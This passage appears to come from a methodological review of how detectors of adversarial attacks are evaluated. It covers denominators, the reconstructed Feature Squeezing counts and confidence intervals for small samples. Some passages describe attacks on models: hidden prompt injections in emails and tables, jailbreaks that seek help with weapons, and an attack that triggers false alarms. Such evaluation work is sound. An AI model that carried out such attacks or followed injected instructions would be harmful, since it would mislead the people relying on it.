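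The same argument gives a stronger guarantee. If overall accuracy is lowest at one of the ends, it can never fall below the smaller of the two accuracies, which is at least as large as their product. For FGSM, the researchers select a false alarm rate of 10% because the product is highest there (82.28%, against 81.04% at 5%). But the smaller accuracy is 84.60% at 10% and 88.53% at 5%, so an operator who wants the highest worst-case accuracy should choose 5%.

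They also give a bound for operators who know that attacks will not exceed some maximum share of inputs. When system clean accuracy is higher than system accuracy under attack, the bound adds (1 − maximum share) × (system clean accuracy − system accuracy under attack) to the product. With a maximum of 1%, the bound is highest at the 1% false alarm setting, where it guarantees an overall accuracy of 85.69%. The exact minimum at that setting is 91.57%, which is the overall accuracy when exactly 1% of inputs are attacks. Calculating overall accuracy at the maximum share is simpler than using the bound and leads to the same setting here.

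### What different measures count as an error

Researchers have proposed several other measures for a classifier that can reject inputs. They all count an attacked input as an error if it gets a wrong label and no alarm. They disagree about alarms:

| Measure | Alarm on a clean input | Alarm on an attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected success rate | not included | no error |
| Robust risk with detection | error | no error |
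| Standard robust error | error | error |
| Total robust loss | error | an error that counts for less as the alteration grows |

Like the adversarial detection rate, the undetected success rate leaves out clean inputs, so it needs to be read with a false alarm rate, which *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) reports. It also does not show whether the classifier or the detector stopped the attacks. In the 2019 tests on digits, no FGSM picture succeeded undetected against any of three classifiers, but the attack had fooled one of them on 11% of pictures and another on 85%.

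The undetected success rate also depends on how success is defined. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. With the strongest of the three classifiers, Qin and colleagues measured undetected success rates of 19% for the untargeted CW attack and 2% for the targeted one. Only the untargeted rate can be subtracted from 100% to get system accuracy under attack, because the targeted rate leaves out pictures that were given a different wrong label.

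An undetected success rate applies to one threshold. *AUGRC*, a measure for classifiers that reject their least certain answers, averages the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong over all possible rejection levels. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports AUGRC separately for clean and attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, one version of its training method was less accurate under AutoAttack than another (54.89% against 56.15%), but its AUGRC was slightly better on attacked pictures (10.57 against 10.62, where lower is better) and clearly better on clean ones (2.19 against 2.73). The classifier that is more accurate under attack is therefore not always the better one to combine with rejection.

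Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines clean and attacked inputs into a single figure. Robust risk with detection is the share of pictures for which the system rejects or mislabels the clean version, or gives a wrong label without an alarm to some alteration within a fixed size limit. Because rejected clean pictures count as errors, a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. The measure requires no assumption about what share of inputs are attacked, because the system has to handle both the clean and altered versions of each picture. It also covers every alteration within the limit, whereas an experiment can try only some of them.

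Few papers report this risk, so Tramèr estimates an upper limit by adding the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44% and imply that the system handles at least 56% of pictures correctly. The sum counts some pictures twice, such as a clean one that the classifier mislabels and the detector flags. For the PGD test at 5% false alarms, the sum is 5% + 0.73% + 7.51% = 13.24%. The system accuracies give a tighter range of 11.30% to 12.03% if the attacked pictures are altered versions of the clean ones. Both calculations wrongly treat PGD as the worst possible attack.

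A single figure let Tramèr compare detectors with classifiers that cannot reject anything. If a system labels a picture correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to some size, it can be turned into a classifier that never rejects pictures altered by up to half that size. The classifier searches all inputs within half that size of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the original picture is in range, and any input it finds is close enough to the original to be labelled correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but it shows that a good detector implies an equally good classifier for alterations half as large. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far better than any then known. One such classifier would have been 75%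 accurate on alterations for which the best existing classifier reached 30%. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, so the attacks used to test the detectors were probably too weak.

Neither the undetected success rate nor robust risk with detection counts an alarm on an attacked input as an error. Chen and colleagues object that if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a human may have to take over. They tested CCAT, an earlier method that rejects pictures when the classifier's confidence is low, on handwritten digits. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean pictures, and its robust risk with detection was 24.5%. But an attacker could make it reject 99.30% of the pictures by changing each pixel by 0.02 or less.

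Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, stratified rejection, in which the penalty for rejecting a picture depends on how much it has been altered. Rejecting a clean picture is penalised as heavily as mislabelling it, and the penalty never rises as the alteration grows. In the simplest version, a rejection counts as a full error up to a chosen alteration size and carries no penalty beyond it. Setting that size to zero gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to the largest alteration the attacker is allowed gives standard robust error, which counts every rejection as a mistake. They recommend plotting the error for all sizes in between, so that readers can apply their own penalties. The total robust loss is a weighted average of that curve.

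For CCAT, counting alarms as errors for changes of up to 0.02 raises the loss from 0.245 to 0.994. The researchers' own method, which rejects a picture if small changes to it would alter the label, stays at about 0.10. But its loss was higher than a simpler method's, 0.133 against 0.075, when attacks were limited to 0.3 per pixel and the penalty for rejecting a picture fell gradually as the alteration grew. Their method tends to reject large alterations, and this penalty still applied to those rejections.

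Whether the detector helped the strongest of the three classifiers in Yun and colleagues' independence check depends on how much harm its alarms do. The detector raised system accuracy under attack from 55.88% to 83.08%. But it also flagged most of the attacked pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the share that received a correct label fell from 55.88% to about 10%.

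## Which attacked inputs are counted, and how few may remain

Papers calculate detection rates over different sets of attacked inputs. Some count every attacked input, some count only successful attacks, and others count only successful attacks on inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Detecting a failed attack therefore raises the rate only in papers that count every attacked input.

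The resulting rates can differ widely. In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and an attacker then alters all 1,000.

| Classifier's label | Pictures | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack, wrong after it | 540 | 513 |
| Wrong before and after | 100 | 50 |
| Correct before and after | 360 | 108 |

The same 671 alarms give three adversarial detection rates:

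| Attacked inputs counted | Adversarial detection rate |
|---|---|
| All attacked inputs | 671 of 1,000, or 67.1% |
| All that end up with a wrong label | 563 of 640, or 88.0% |
| Only those whose label was correct before the attack | 513 of 540, or 95.0% |

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses the widest denominator, dividing detected adversarial inputs by all adversarial inputs. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which protects models that process both pictures and text, likewise has to tell whether a picture has been altered, regardless of whether the alteration worked.

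*Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) counts only attacks that changed the classifier's answer. The classifier labels network traffic records as normal or as intrusions. They altered all 8,853 test records, and the classifier changed its answer on 2,821. The detector flagged 1,731 of those, which gives the published detection rate of 61.36%. Over all altered records, the rate could be from 19.6% to 87.7%, depending on how many of the other 6,032 the detector flagged.

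Some of the 2,821 changed answers counted as "successes" may have been corrections. The classifier's accuracy was between 90% and 93%, so it mislabelled roughly 600 to 900 of the unaltered records. There are only two labels, so changing the answer on one of those records makes it correct.

Counting only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack avoids this problem. In their adaptive tests, Yun and colleagues measure the share of these inputs on which the attack fools the classifier, and then the share of those successful attacks that escape the detector. Multiplying the two gives the exact undetected success rate for these inputs, because the second share is measured only on successful attacks.

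Vashagh and Razavi-Far also start from correctly labelled pictures, but they collect a fixed quota of 1,000 successful attacks, 100 for each label the attacker wanted the classifier to give. The quota guarantees a reasonable sample size, but the number of successful attacks then does not show how hard the classifier was to fool.

*RedHerring Attack* (2025) instead treats failed attacks as inputs that the detector should let through. Its attack alters a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. On a collection of news articles, one detector flagged 685 of 1,000 altered texts, and the classifier labelled 673 of those 685 correctly. A paper that counted all attacked inputs would report a detection rate of 68.5%, whereas *RedHerring Attack* counts the 685 alarms as false alarms.

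Which attacked inputs to count depends on what the alarm is for. An operator who wants to know how much harm gets through needs the detection rate on successful attacks. One who wants to identify and block attackers should also count failed attempts, since an attacker may fail many times before finding an input that works.

Leaving out failed attacks sometimes makes little difference. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) hid instructions in emails and tables, ran three prompt-injection detectors on them, and checked whether two language models followed the instructions. The injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so leaving out the failed ones shrinks both groups in about the same proportion and barely changes the detection rate. These detectors use only the text and respond mainly to harmful-sounding content, which may have little to do with whether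 an injection works. Many image detectors use the classifier's own outputs, so their alarms are more closely tied to whether the attack succeeded.

### How many successful attacks to expect

The expected size of the adversarial subset, if it contains only successful attacks on correctly labelled inputs, is:

expected count = test inputs × clean accuracy × attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the classifier gets right that it misclassifies after the attack. With 1,000 test inputs, a clean accuracy of 99.5% and an attack success rate of 4%, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.995 × 0.04, or about 40. The actual number varies by chance, and another 1,000 inputs could easily give 34 or 46.

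Papers often report accuracy under attack instead of the attack success rate. If inputs that were mislabelled before the attack stay mislabelled, the count also equals the number of test inputs times the drop in accuracy. In this example, accuracy under attack is 95.5%, so the count is again 1,000 × (99.5% − 95.5%) = 40.

It is tempting to think that a classifier with a clean accuracy near 100% will leave few successful attacks to count. The formula shows the opposite, since a higher clean accuracy gives the attacker more correct labels to overturn:

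| Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 995 |
| 99.5% | 50% | 49.8% | 498 |
| 99.5% | 4% | 95.5% | 40 |
| 70.0% | 4% | 67.2% | 28 |

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits whose clean accuracy was 98.73%. Several of their attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%, which means about 9,870 successful attacks if all 10,000 test images were attacked. The mildest version of FGSM left accuracy at 76.97%, which would still mean about 2,180 successful attacks.

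For a given number of attacked inputs, the adversarial subset is very small only when accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy. A quota of successful attacks is then hard to fill. At a 4% success rate, collecting 1,000 successful attacks would take about 25,000 test inputs, but the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 each.

### Feature Squeezing: 100% detection on 26 pictures

A test can also have few successful attacks because the researchers tried few. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested a detector that simplifies a picture and compares the classifier's output before and after. For MNIST, one simplification turned every pixel black or white, and the other replaced each pixel with the median of a small block of neighbours. The detector flagged a picture if either changed the label probabilities by more than a threshold.

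The MNIST classifier had a clean accuracy of 99.43%, but the ten attacks succeeded on between 46% and 100% of pictures. Because the slowest attack took over a minute per picture on MNIST and 16 minutes on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues attacked only the first 100 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. They pooled the attacked pictures with an equal number of clean ones and split the pool in half at random. They used one half to set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean pictures exceeded it, and the other half to measure the detection rates.

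FGSM fooled the classifier on 46 of the 100 pictures, so we would expect about 23 successes in the second half. The actual number was 26, which follows from the published detection rates. Four detectors, each using a single simplification, caught 100%, 73.1%, 61.5% and 38.5% of the successful FGSM pictures. These rates equal 26, 19, 16 and 10 out of 26, and no other denominator up to 46 gives 73.1%. The final detector's "100%" on FGSM was therefore 26 out of 26. One miss would have lowered it to 96.2%, and even a perfect score on so few pictures is compatible with a true rate well below 100%.

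The same method gives counts for the other attacks. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps. JSMA and one version of the CW attack change only a few pixels, but may change them a lot. In this table, the first column of numbers follows from the published success rates, and the other two are reconstructions:

| Attack on MNIST | Successes / attempts, both halves | Successes in the measured half | Flagged |
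|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46 / 100 | 26 | 26 |
| BIM | 91 / 100 | 47 | 46 |
| JSMA, two targets | 119 / 200 | 60 | 60 |
| CW changing few pixels, two targets | 200 / 200 | 93 | 86 |
| Two other CW versions, two targets each | 399 / 400 | 207 | 207 |
| Total | 855 / 1,000 | 433 | 425 |

The total of 425 out of 433 matches the published detection rate of 98.15%. Seven of the eight misses came from one version of CW. Xu and colleagues picked this pair of simplifications because it did best on these same pictures, which tends to inflate the detection rate.

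They published the detection rates for successful and failed attacks side by side, which few papers do. The counts in brackets are again reconstructions:

| Data | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% (425 of 433) | 20.00% (13 of 65) | 3.98% (20 of 502) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% (459 of 543) | 22.22% (2 of 9) | 4.93% (27 of 548) |

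The 22.22% alarm rate on failed attacks could mean 2 of 9 or 4 of 18, but only 2 of 9 fits the 4.93% false alarm rate on clean pictures. The measured half of the CIFAR-10 data had 1,100 pictures. If 18 were failed attacks, 539 would be clean, and no whole number of false alarms among 539 rounds to 4.93%. If nine were failed attacks, 548 would be clean, and 27 false alarms among 548 is 4.93%. The 22.22% is therefore based on only nine pictures, despite being reported to two decimals, and one more alarm would have raised it to 33.33%.

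The detector flags failed attacks more often than clean pictures but far less often than successful ones. Xu and colleagues explain that the classifier's outputs for the original and simplified picture are more alike when an attack fails. They left failed attacks out of their AUROC because it isn't clear what the detector should do with them. They also didn't count alarms on failed attacks as false alarms, because they think these alarms can give early warning.

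If s is the share of attacks that succeed, the rates are related as follows:

rate on all attacks = s × rate on successful attacks + (1 − s) × rate on failed attacks

On MNIST, counting all attacks instead of only successful ones lowers the detection rate from 98.15% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10 it lowers the rate by only one percentage point, because almost every attack succeeded. The gap would be much larger for a classifier that resists most attacks. If only 4% of attacks succeeded, and the detection rates for successful and failed attacks stayed the same as on MNIST, the detector would catch 98.15% of successful attacks but only 23.1% of all attacks.

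The detection rate can also be higher on all attacks than on successful ones. If 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the detector misses 20 of those 40 but catches every other attack, it detects 98% of all attacks but only half of the successful ones.

The choice of denominator can also favour one detector over another. Xu and colleagues compared their detector, Feature Squeezing, with MagNet, which uses a neural network trained to reproduce clean pictures and checks how well it reproduces each new one. At a false alarm rate of 0.40% on MNIST, MagNet led by 16.9 percentage points on successful attacks (95.61% against 78.75%) and by 22.7 points on all attacks (91.77% against 69.08%). These rates correspond to MagNet flagging 43 of the 65 failed attacks and Feature Squeezing flagging 3. A likely reason is that poor reproduction can reveal altered pixels even when the classifier's answer hasn't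 changed.

### A stronger classifier leaves different attacks

Counting only successful attacks makes the detection rate depend on the classifier. A stronger classifier withstands more attacks, so fewer are counted, and those may be easier or harder to detect.

Suppose 1,000 attacked pictures include 800 with conspicuous alterations, which a detector always catches, and 200 with subtle ones, of which it catches half. Three classifiers use this detector, and it makes the same decision on each picture every time:

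| Classifier | Successful attacks: conspicuous + subtle | Detection rate on successful attacks | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 + 200 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 20 + 20 | 75% | 1% |
| C | 36 + 4 | 95% | 0.2% |

Classifier B has the lowest detection rate, but only a tenth as many attacks get past the whole system as with classifier A. The detection rates of 75%, 90% and 95% describe three different sets of attacks, so they can't be used to compare detectors, and this example has only one detector. The undetected success rate can be compared across classifiers because its denominator includes every attempt.

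In practice the attacks differ too, since an attacker designs them for a particular classifier. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on adversarial pictures. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 95.36% on clean pictures and 0.22% under attack, while the adversarially trained classifier's was 82.67% and 53.58%. On 10,000 test pictures, these differences imply about 9,510 successful attacks against the first classifier and 2,910 against the second. The classifier with the lower clean accuracy therefore leaves less than a third as many successful attacks.

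Pang and colleagues point out that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers label more than half of attacked inputs correctly. They conclude that a system should reject inputs that the classifier will mislabel, attacked or not. The ordinary classifier mislabels 99.78% of attacked inputs, so rejecting attacked inputs is almost the same as rejecting mislabeled ones. With the adversarially trained classifier, a detector that flagged every attacked input would reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

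Even two ordinary classifiers with similar clean accuracy can leave very different sets of successful attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues retested Feature Squeezing with their own MNIST classifier, whose clean accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower than the original's. FGSM attacks of nearly the same size (a maximum change per pixel of 0.31 instead of 0.30) succeeded about 91% of the time instead of 46%. The detector caught 98.02% of the successful attacks, compared with 26 out of 26 in the original test. The slightly lower detection rate doesn't show that the detector did worse, because it comes from a different classifier and a far larger set of pictures, including many of a kind that the first classifier might have labelled correctly.

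An attack can also succeed more often on some types of input than on others, which changes the mix of inputs in the adversarial subset. In the network traffic test, the classifier labelled 35% of records as intrusions before the attack. The attack changed 66.84% of the "intrusion" labels but only 13.41% of the "normal" ones. Records first labelled as intrusions therefore made up 72% of the adversarial subset, and the detection rate of 61.36% mostly reflects the detector's performance on those records.

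### When no attack succeeds

If a model is strong enough to resist every jailbreak, there are no successful jailbreaks to count. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily jailbreaks get language models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. An automated evaluator read each response and decided whether the jailbreak had worked. The evaluator judges outputs instead of inputs, but its error rates work the same way as a detector's. Its miss rate is the share of successful jailbreaks that it fails to recognise, or 100% minus its detection rate.

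To measure the evaluator's errors, people labelled 600 responses from four models. For the two models that had often given in to jailbreaks in earlier runs, Timm and colleagues chose a sample with equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they drew 100 responses each at random. The final results were:

| Model | Responses labelled | Successful jailbreaks | Missed by the evaluator | Miss rate |
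|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | cannot be computed |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | cannot be computed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 172 | 85 | 21 | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 228 | 161 | 37 | 23.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluator agreed with the human labels on all 100 responses, so its accuracy was 100% and its false alarm rate was 0%. Its miss rate is undefined because the human labelers found no jailbreaks in the sample. An evaluator that never reported a jailbreak would have had the same accuracy.

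A rate based on only a few cases is unstable, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. People first labelled five of its responses as successful jailbreaks, and the evaluator had missed all five, so the evaluator's miss rate was 100%. Reviewers then rechecked every disagreement between the evaluator and the human labels, without knowing what either had decided. They reclassified all five responses as failures, which left no successful jailbreaks and made the miss rate undefined. Because they rechecked only disagreements, they would not have found a jailbreak that both the evaluator and the first human label had missed.

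Overall, the evaluator missed 58 of 246 successful jailbreaks (23.6%). All 246 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Applying that rate to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 would assume that the rare jailbreaks that work on them are as easy to recognise as the common ones that work on weaker models. The 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 provide no evidence for that assumption.

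## How uncertain a detection rate is on a small sample

A detector can score 100% by luck. Suppose its true adversarial detection rate is 95%, meaning it would catch 95% of an unlimited supply of attacks like the ones in the test. If each test attack is an independent draw from that supply, the chance of catching 26 out of 26 is 0.95^26, or about 26%. A detector with a true rate of 90% would do so about 6% of the time. Feature Squeezing caught 26 out of 26 FGSM attacks, and a 95% interval shows which true rates are compatible with that score.

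Independence means that the result for one attack doesn't change the odds for the next. Attacks made from the same picture or template usually aren't independent, and the intervals below are then too narrow.

The sample size n is the rate's own denominator, so for the adversarial detection rate in the invented test it is 50, not 1,050.

### The usual standard error is zero at 100%

The standard error measures how much an observed rate typically varies from one test to the next. If p is the observed rate, the usual formula is:

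standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The textbook 95% interval, or Wald interval, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent draws follow a bell curve. The invented detector caught 45 of 50 attacks, so its standard error is 4.2 percentage points and the interval is 81.7% to 98.3%. For its clean detection rate, 990 out of 1,000, the interval is narrower, at 98.4% to 99.6%.

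At 26 out of 26, 1 − p is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. One attack caught out of one would give the same interval. This happens because the formula uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate, and an observed rate of 100% makes the estimated variation zero. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting failures in text written by language models, gives this as a reason to avoid the textbook interval, which would be [100%, 100%] for 180 successes out of 180.

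Rates slightly below 100% cause a different problem. For 19 out of 20, the textbook interval is 85.4% to 104.6%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, doesn't help with perfect scores. It draws new samples from the test results, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies between them. When all 26 results are catches, every new sample contains only catches, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

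### The Wilson interval

Wilson's 1927 method finds the range of true rates that would make the observed rate unsurprising. It includes each candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, calculating the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one.

For a perfect score the algebra is short. Let t be the lowest true rate that the interval includes. The observed 100% must then be exactly 1.96 standard errors above t:

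1 − t = 1.96 × √(t × (1 − t) / n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 − t = 3.84 × t / n, and so:

t = n / (n + 3.84)

For 26 out of 26, the lower limit is 26 / 29.84, or 87.1%. The upper limit is 100%.

When the detector catches x of n attacks, the same reasoning leads to a quadratic equation with these two solutions:

(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(n × p × (1 − p) + 0.96)

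The centre of the interval is roughly the rate the detector would have if the test had contained two more catches and two more misses. When the measured rate is close to 100%, this moves the centre below it, so the interval extends further below the measured rate than above it. For the invented detector, which caught 45 out of 50, the interval is 78.6% to 95.7%, noticeably lower than the textbook interval.

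### Clopper–Pearson and the rule of three

The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve to approximate the spread of results, while the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper limit is the rate at which a result at least as bad has that chance. For 26 out of 26, the lower limit t solves t^26 = 0.025, which gives 86.8%.

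If the draws are independent, at least 95% of 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true detection rate, whatever that rate is and however small the sample. Wilson intervals contain it close to 95% of the time on average, but their coverage can fall below 95% for some rates and sample sizes.

The rule of three is a shortcut for when a detector misses none of n test cases. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is at most 3/n, so the detection rate is at least 1 − 3/n. The 3 comes from solving t^n = 0.05, where t is the lower limit on the detection rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true detection rate is lower. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, which gives a lower limit of about 1 − 3.7/n. The shortcut is always cautious, especially for small samples. For 10 detections out of 10, it gives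 70%, while the exact one-sided limit is 74.1%.

These are the lower limits for perfect scores:

| Attacks, all caught | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Rule of three (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 72.2% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| 26 | 100% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

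And these are the intervals when the detector catches 95% of the attacks:

| Attacks caught | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 75.1–99.9% |
| 38 of 40 | 88.2–101.8% | 83.5–98.6% | 83.1–99.4% |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% | 88.7–98.4% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.6–96.4% | 93.5–96.2% | 93.5–96.3% |

The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals matters much less than the sample size. A detector that caught 95 of 100 attacks has a Wilson lower limit of 88.8%, compared with 87.1% for one that caught 26 of 26, so the 95% result supports a slightly higher minimum detection rate than the 100% result.

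### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the textbook interval exactly and found it erratic even for large samples.

In one of their cases, an event has a true probability of 0.5%, like a miss by a detector that catches 99.5% of attacks. Coverage rises slowly with the sample size to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one miss, which make up about 15% of all tests at this size. With 591 attacks, one miss gives an interval that just reaches down to 99.5%, but with 592 the interval stops just above it. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953, then falls to 85.2% at n = 954.

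Textbooks often allow the standard interval when a test is expected to produce at least five catches and five misses. Brown and colleagues showed that its coverage can still fall to 87.0% in large samples that meet this condition, while the Wilson interval's worst case is 93.6%. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never fall below the nominal level.

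For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simple. It adds about two catches and two misses to the data and then applies the textbook formula. It suits detectors near 100% less well because its upper limit can go above 100%. For 50 catches out of 50, the interval is 91.5% to 101.4%.

The Wilson interval is also unreliable very close to 100%. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage drops to 83.8% when the expected number of misses is about 0.18, which on 100 attacks means a true detection rate of 99.82%. About 16% of such tests contain a miss, and their intervals lie entirely below the true rate. These intervals make an excellent detector look worse than it is, which is usually the safer error for a security claim.

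A detector with a true rate of 99% gets a perfect score in 37% of 100-attack tests, and the textbook interval then wrongly excludes 99%. Across all possible scores, the textbook interval contains the true rate in 63% of tests, compared with 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper–Pearson.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the same problem in tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size for every rate, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The textbook and bootstrap intervals both did worse on smaller tests, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%.

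The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all the simulated success rates, and only about one in 20 of those was above 95%. The 63% in the example above is a better guide for a detector whose success rate is close to 100%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items, using artificial data and subsets of real benchmark results. He also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes. Two independent sets of simulations and an exact calculation support using the Wilson interval instead of the textbook one, and it takes no more effort to compute.

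### What a Bayesian prior does near the ceiling

If a test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals computed from it would contain the true rate. This is not the probability that the true rate lies inside any one of those intervals. Bayesian analysis does produce that probability, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the test.

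Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After a test, this becomes a beta distribution with parameters 1 + catches and 1 + misses. For 26 catches out of 26, the probability that the true rate is below t is t^27. Setting this to 2.5% gives a lower limit of 87.2%, almost the same as Wilson's.

The distribution also gives the probability that the detector's true rate is above a given threshold, which a confidence interval can't. The probability that the true rate is at least 95% is 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%. For a true rate of at least 99%, it is only 24%. Under the uniform prior, these probabilities were 5% and 1%.

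Near 100%, such answers depend heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Lower limit after 26 of 26 |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 87.2% |
| Jeffreys, which favours rates near 0% and 100% | 90.9% |
| Confident: equivalent to 98 earlier catches and no misses, added to the uniform prior | 97.1% |

The confident prior already had a lower limit of 96.3% before the test, so the 26 attacks raised it by less than one percentage point. Evidence from earlier tests might justify such a prior, but readers should then see the result without it too. Bowyer and colleagues chose the uniform prior so that the error bars would depend only on the benchmark results. When they simulated models whose true success rates clustered around 83%, this prior made the intervals too wide in small tests, but the problem shrank quickly as the data grew.

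The Jeffreys prior gives an extra 3.7 points, but Brown and colleagues found that its coverage dips sharply near 0% and 100%. They proposed a correction for perfect scores, in which the lower limit solves t^n = 0.025. This is the Clopper–Pearson equation, so the correction lowers the limit from 90.9% to 86.8%.

Software can report an upper limit below 100% even when the detector has never missed. The usual Bayesian interval cuts off 2.5% of the probability on each side, so with a uniform prior it runs from 87.2% to 99.9% here. Brown and colleagues avoid this by setting the upper limit to 100% after a perfect score.

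### How many attacks a claim requires

The equation behind the rule of three also gives the size of test needed to support a claim. To show with one-sided 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of attacks, a perfect score must have a probability of at most 5% if the true rate is 95%. Since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%, the test needs 59 attacks and no misses. Each miss that the plan allows makes the test longer:

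| Claim | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 attacks | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A perfect score on 26 attacks is not quite enough to support even the 90% claim. The tester has to choose the column before the test starts. Someone who sees a miss at attack 40 and then extends the test to 93 has given the detector two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

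A detector can easily fail these tests even if its true rate meets the claim. A detector with a true rate of 99.5% meets the 99% claim but has only a 22% chance of catching 299 out of 299. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 99.93%. A detector that is only moderately better than the claim is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some misses.

Comparing two detectors takes far more data. Suppose their true rates are 98% and 99%, and each is tested on its own set of attacks. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level when the difference is real. The usual formula for the number of attacks per detector is:

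n = 7.85 × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 0.01²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. The result is about 2,300 attacks for each detector, or 4,600 in total.

Halving the miss rate gets harder to demonstrate as detectors improve. Distinguishing a 90% detection rate from 95% takes about 430 attacks per detector, while distinguishing 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700. Better detectors need more attacks because the comparison depends on the number of misses. In both cases, the weaker detector would miss about 45 attacks and the better one about half as many.

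### Testing two detectors on the same attacks

Testing both detectors on the same attacks reduces these numbers. Attacks that both detectors catch, or that both miss, don't show which one is better, so McNemar's test uses only the attacks on which they disagree. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

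Suppose detector A misses 10 of 1,000 attacks and detector B misses 20. Their detection rates are 99.0% and 98.0% in every row below, but the conclusion depends on how many misses they share:

| Missed by both | Missed only by A | Missed only by B | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.099 |

Readers can't work out from two detection rates how many attacks each detector caught that the other missed, so a paper that compares detectors on the same attacks should publish both counts.

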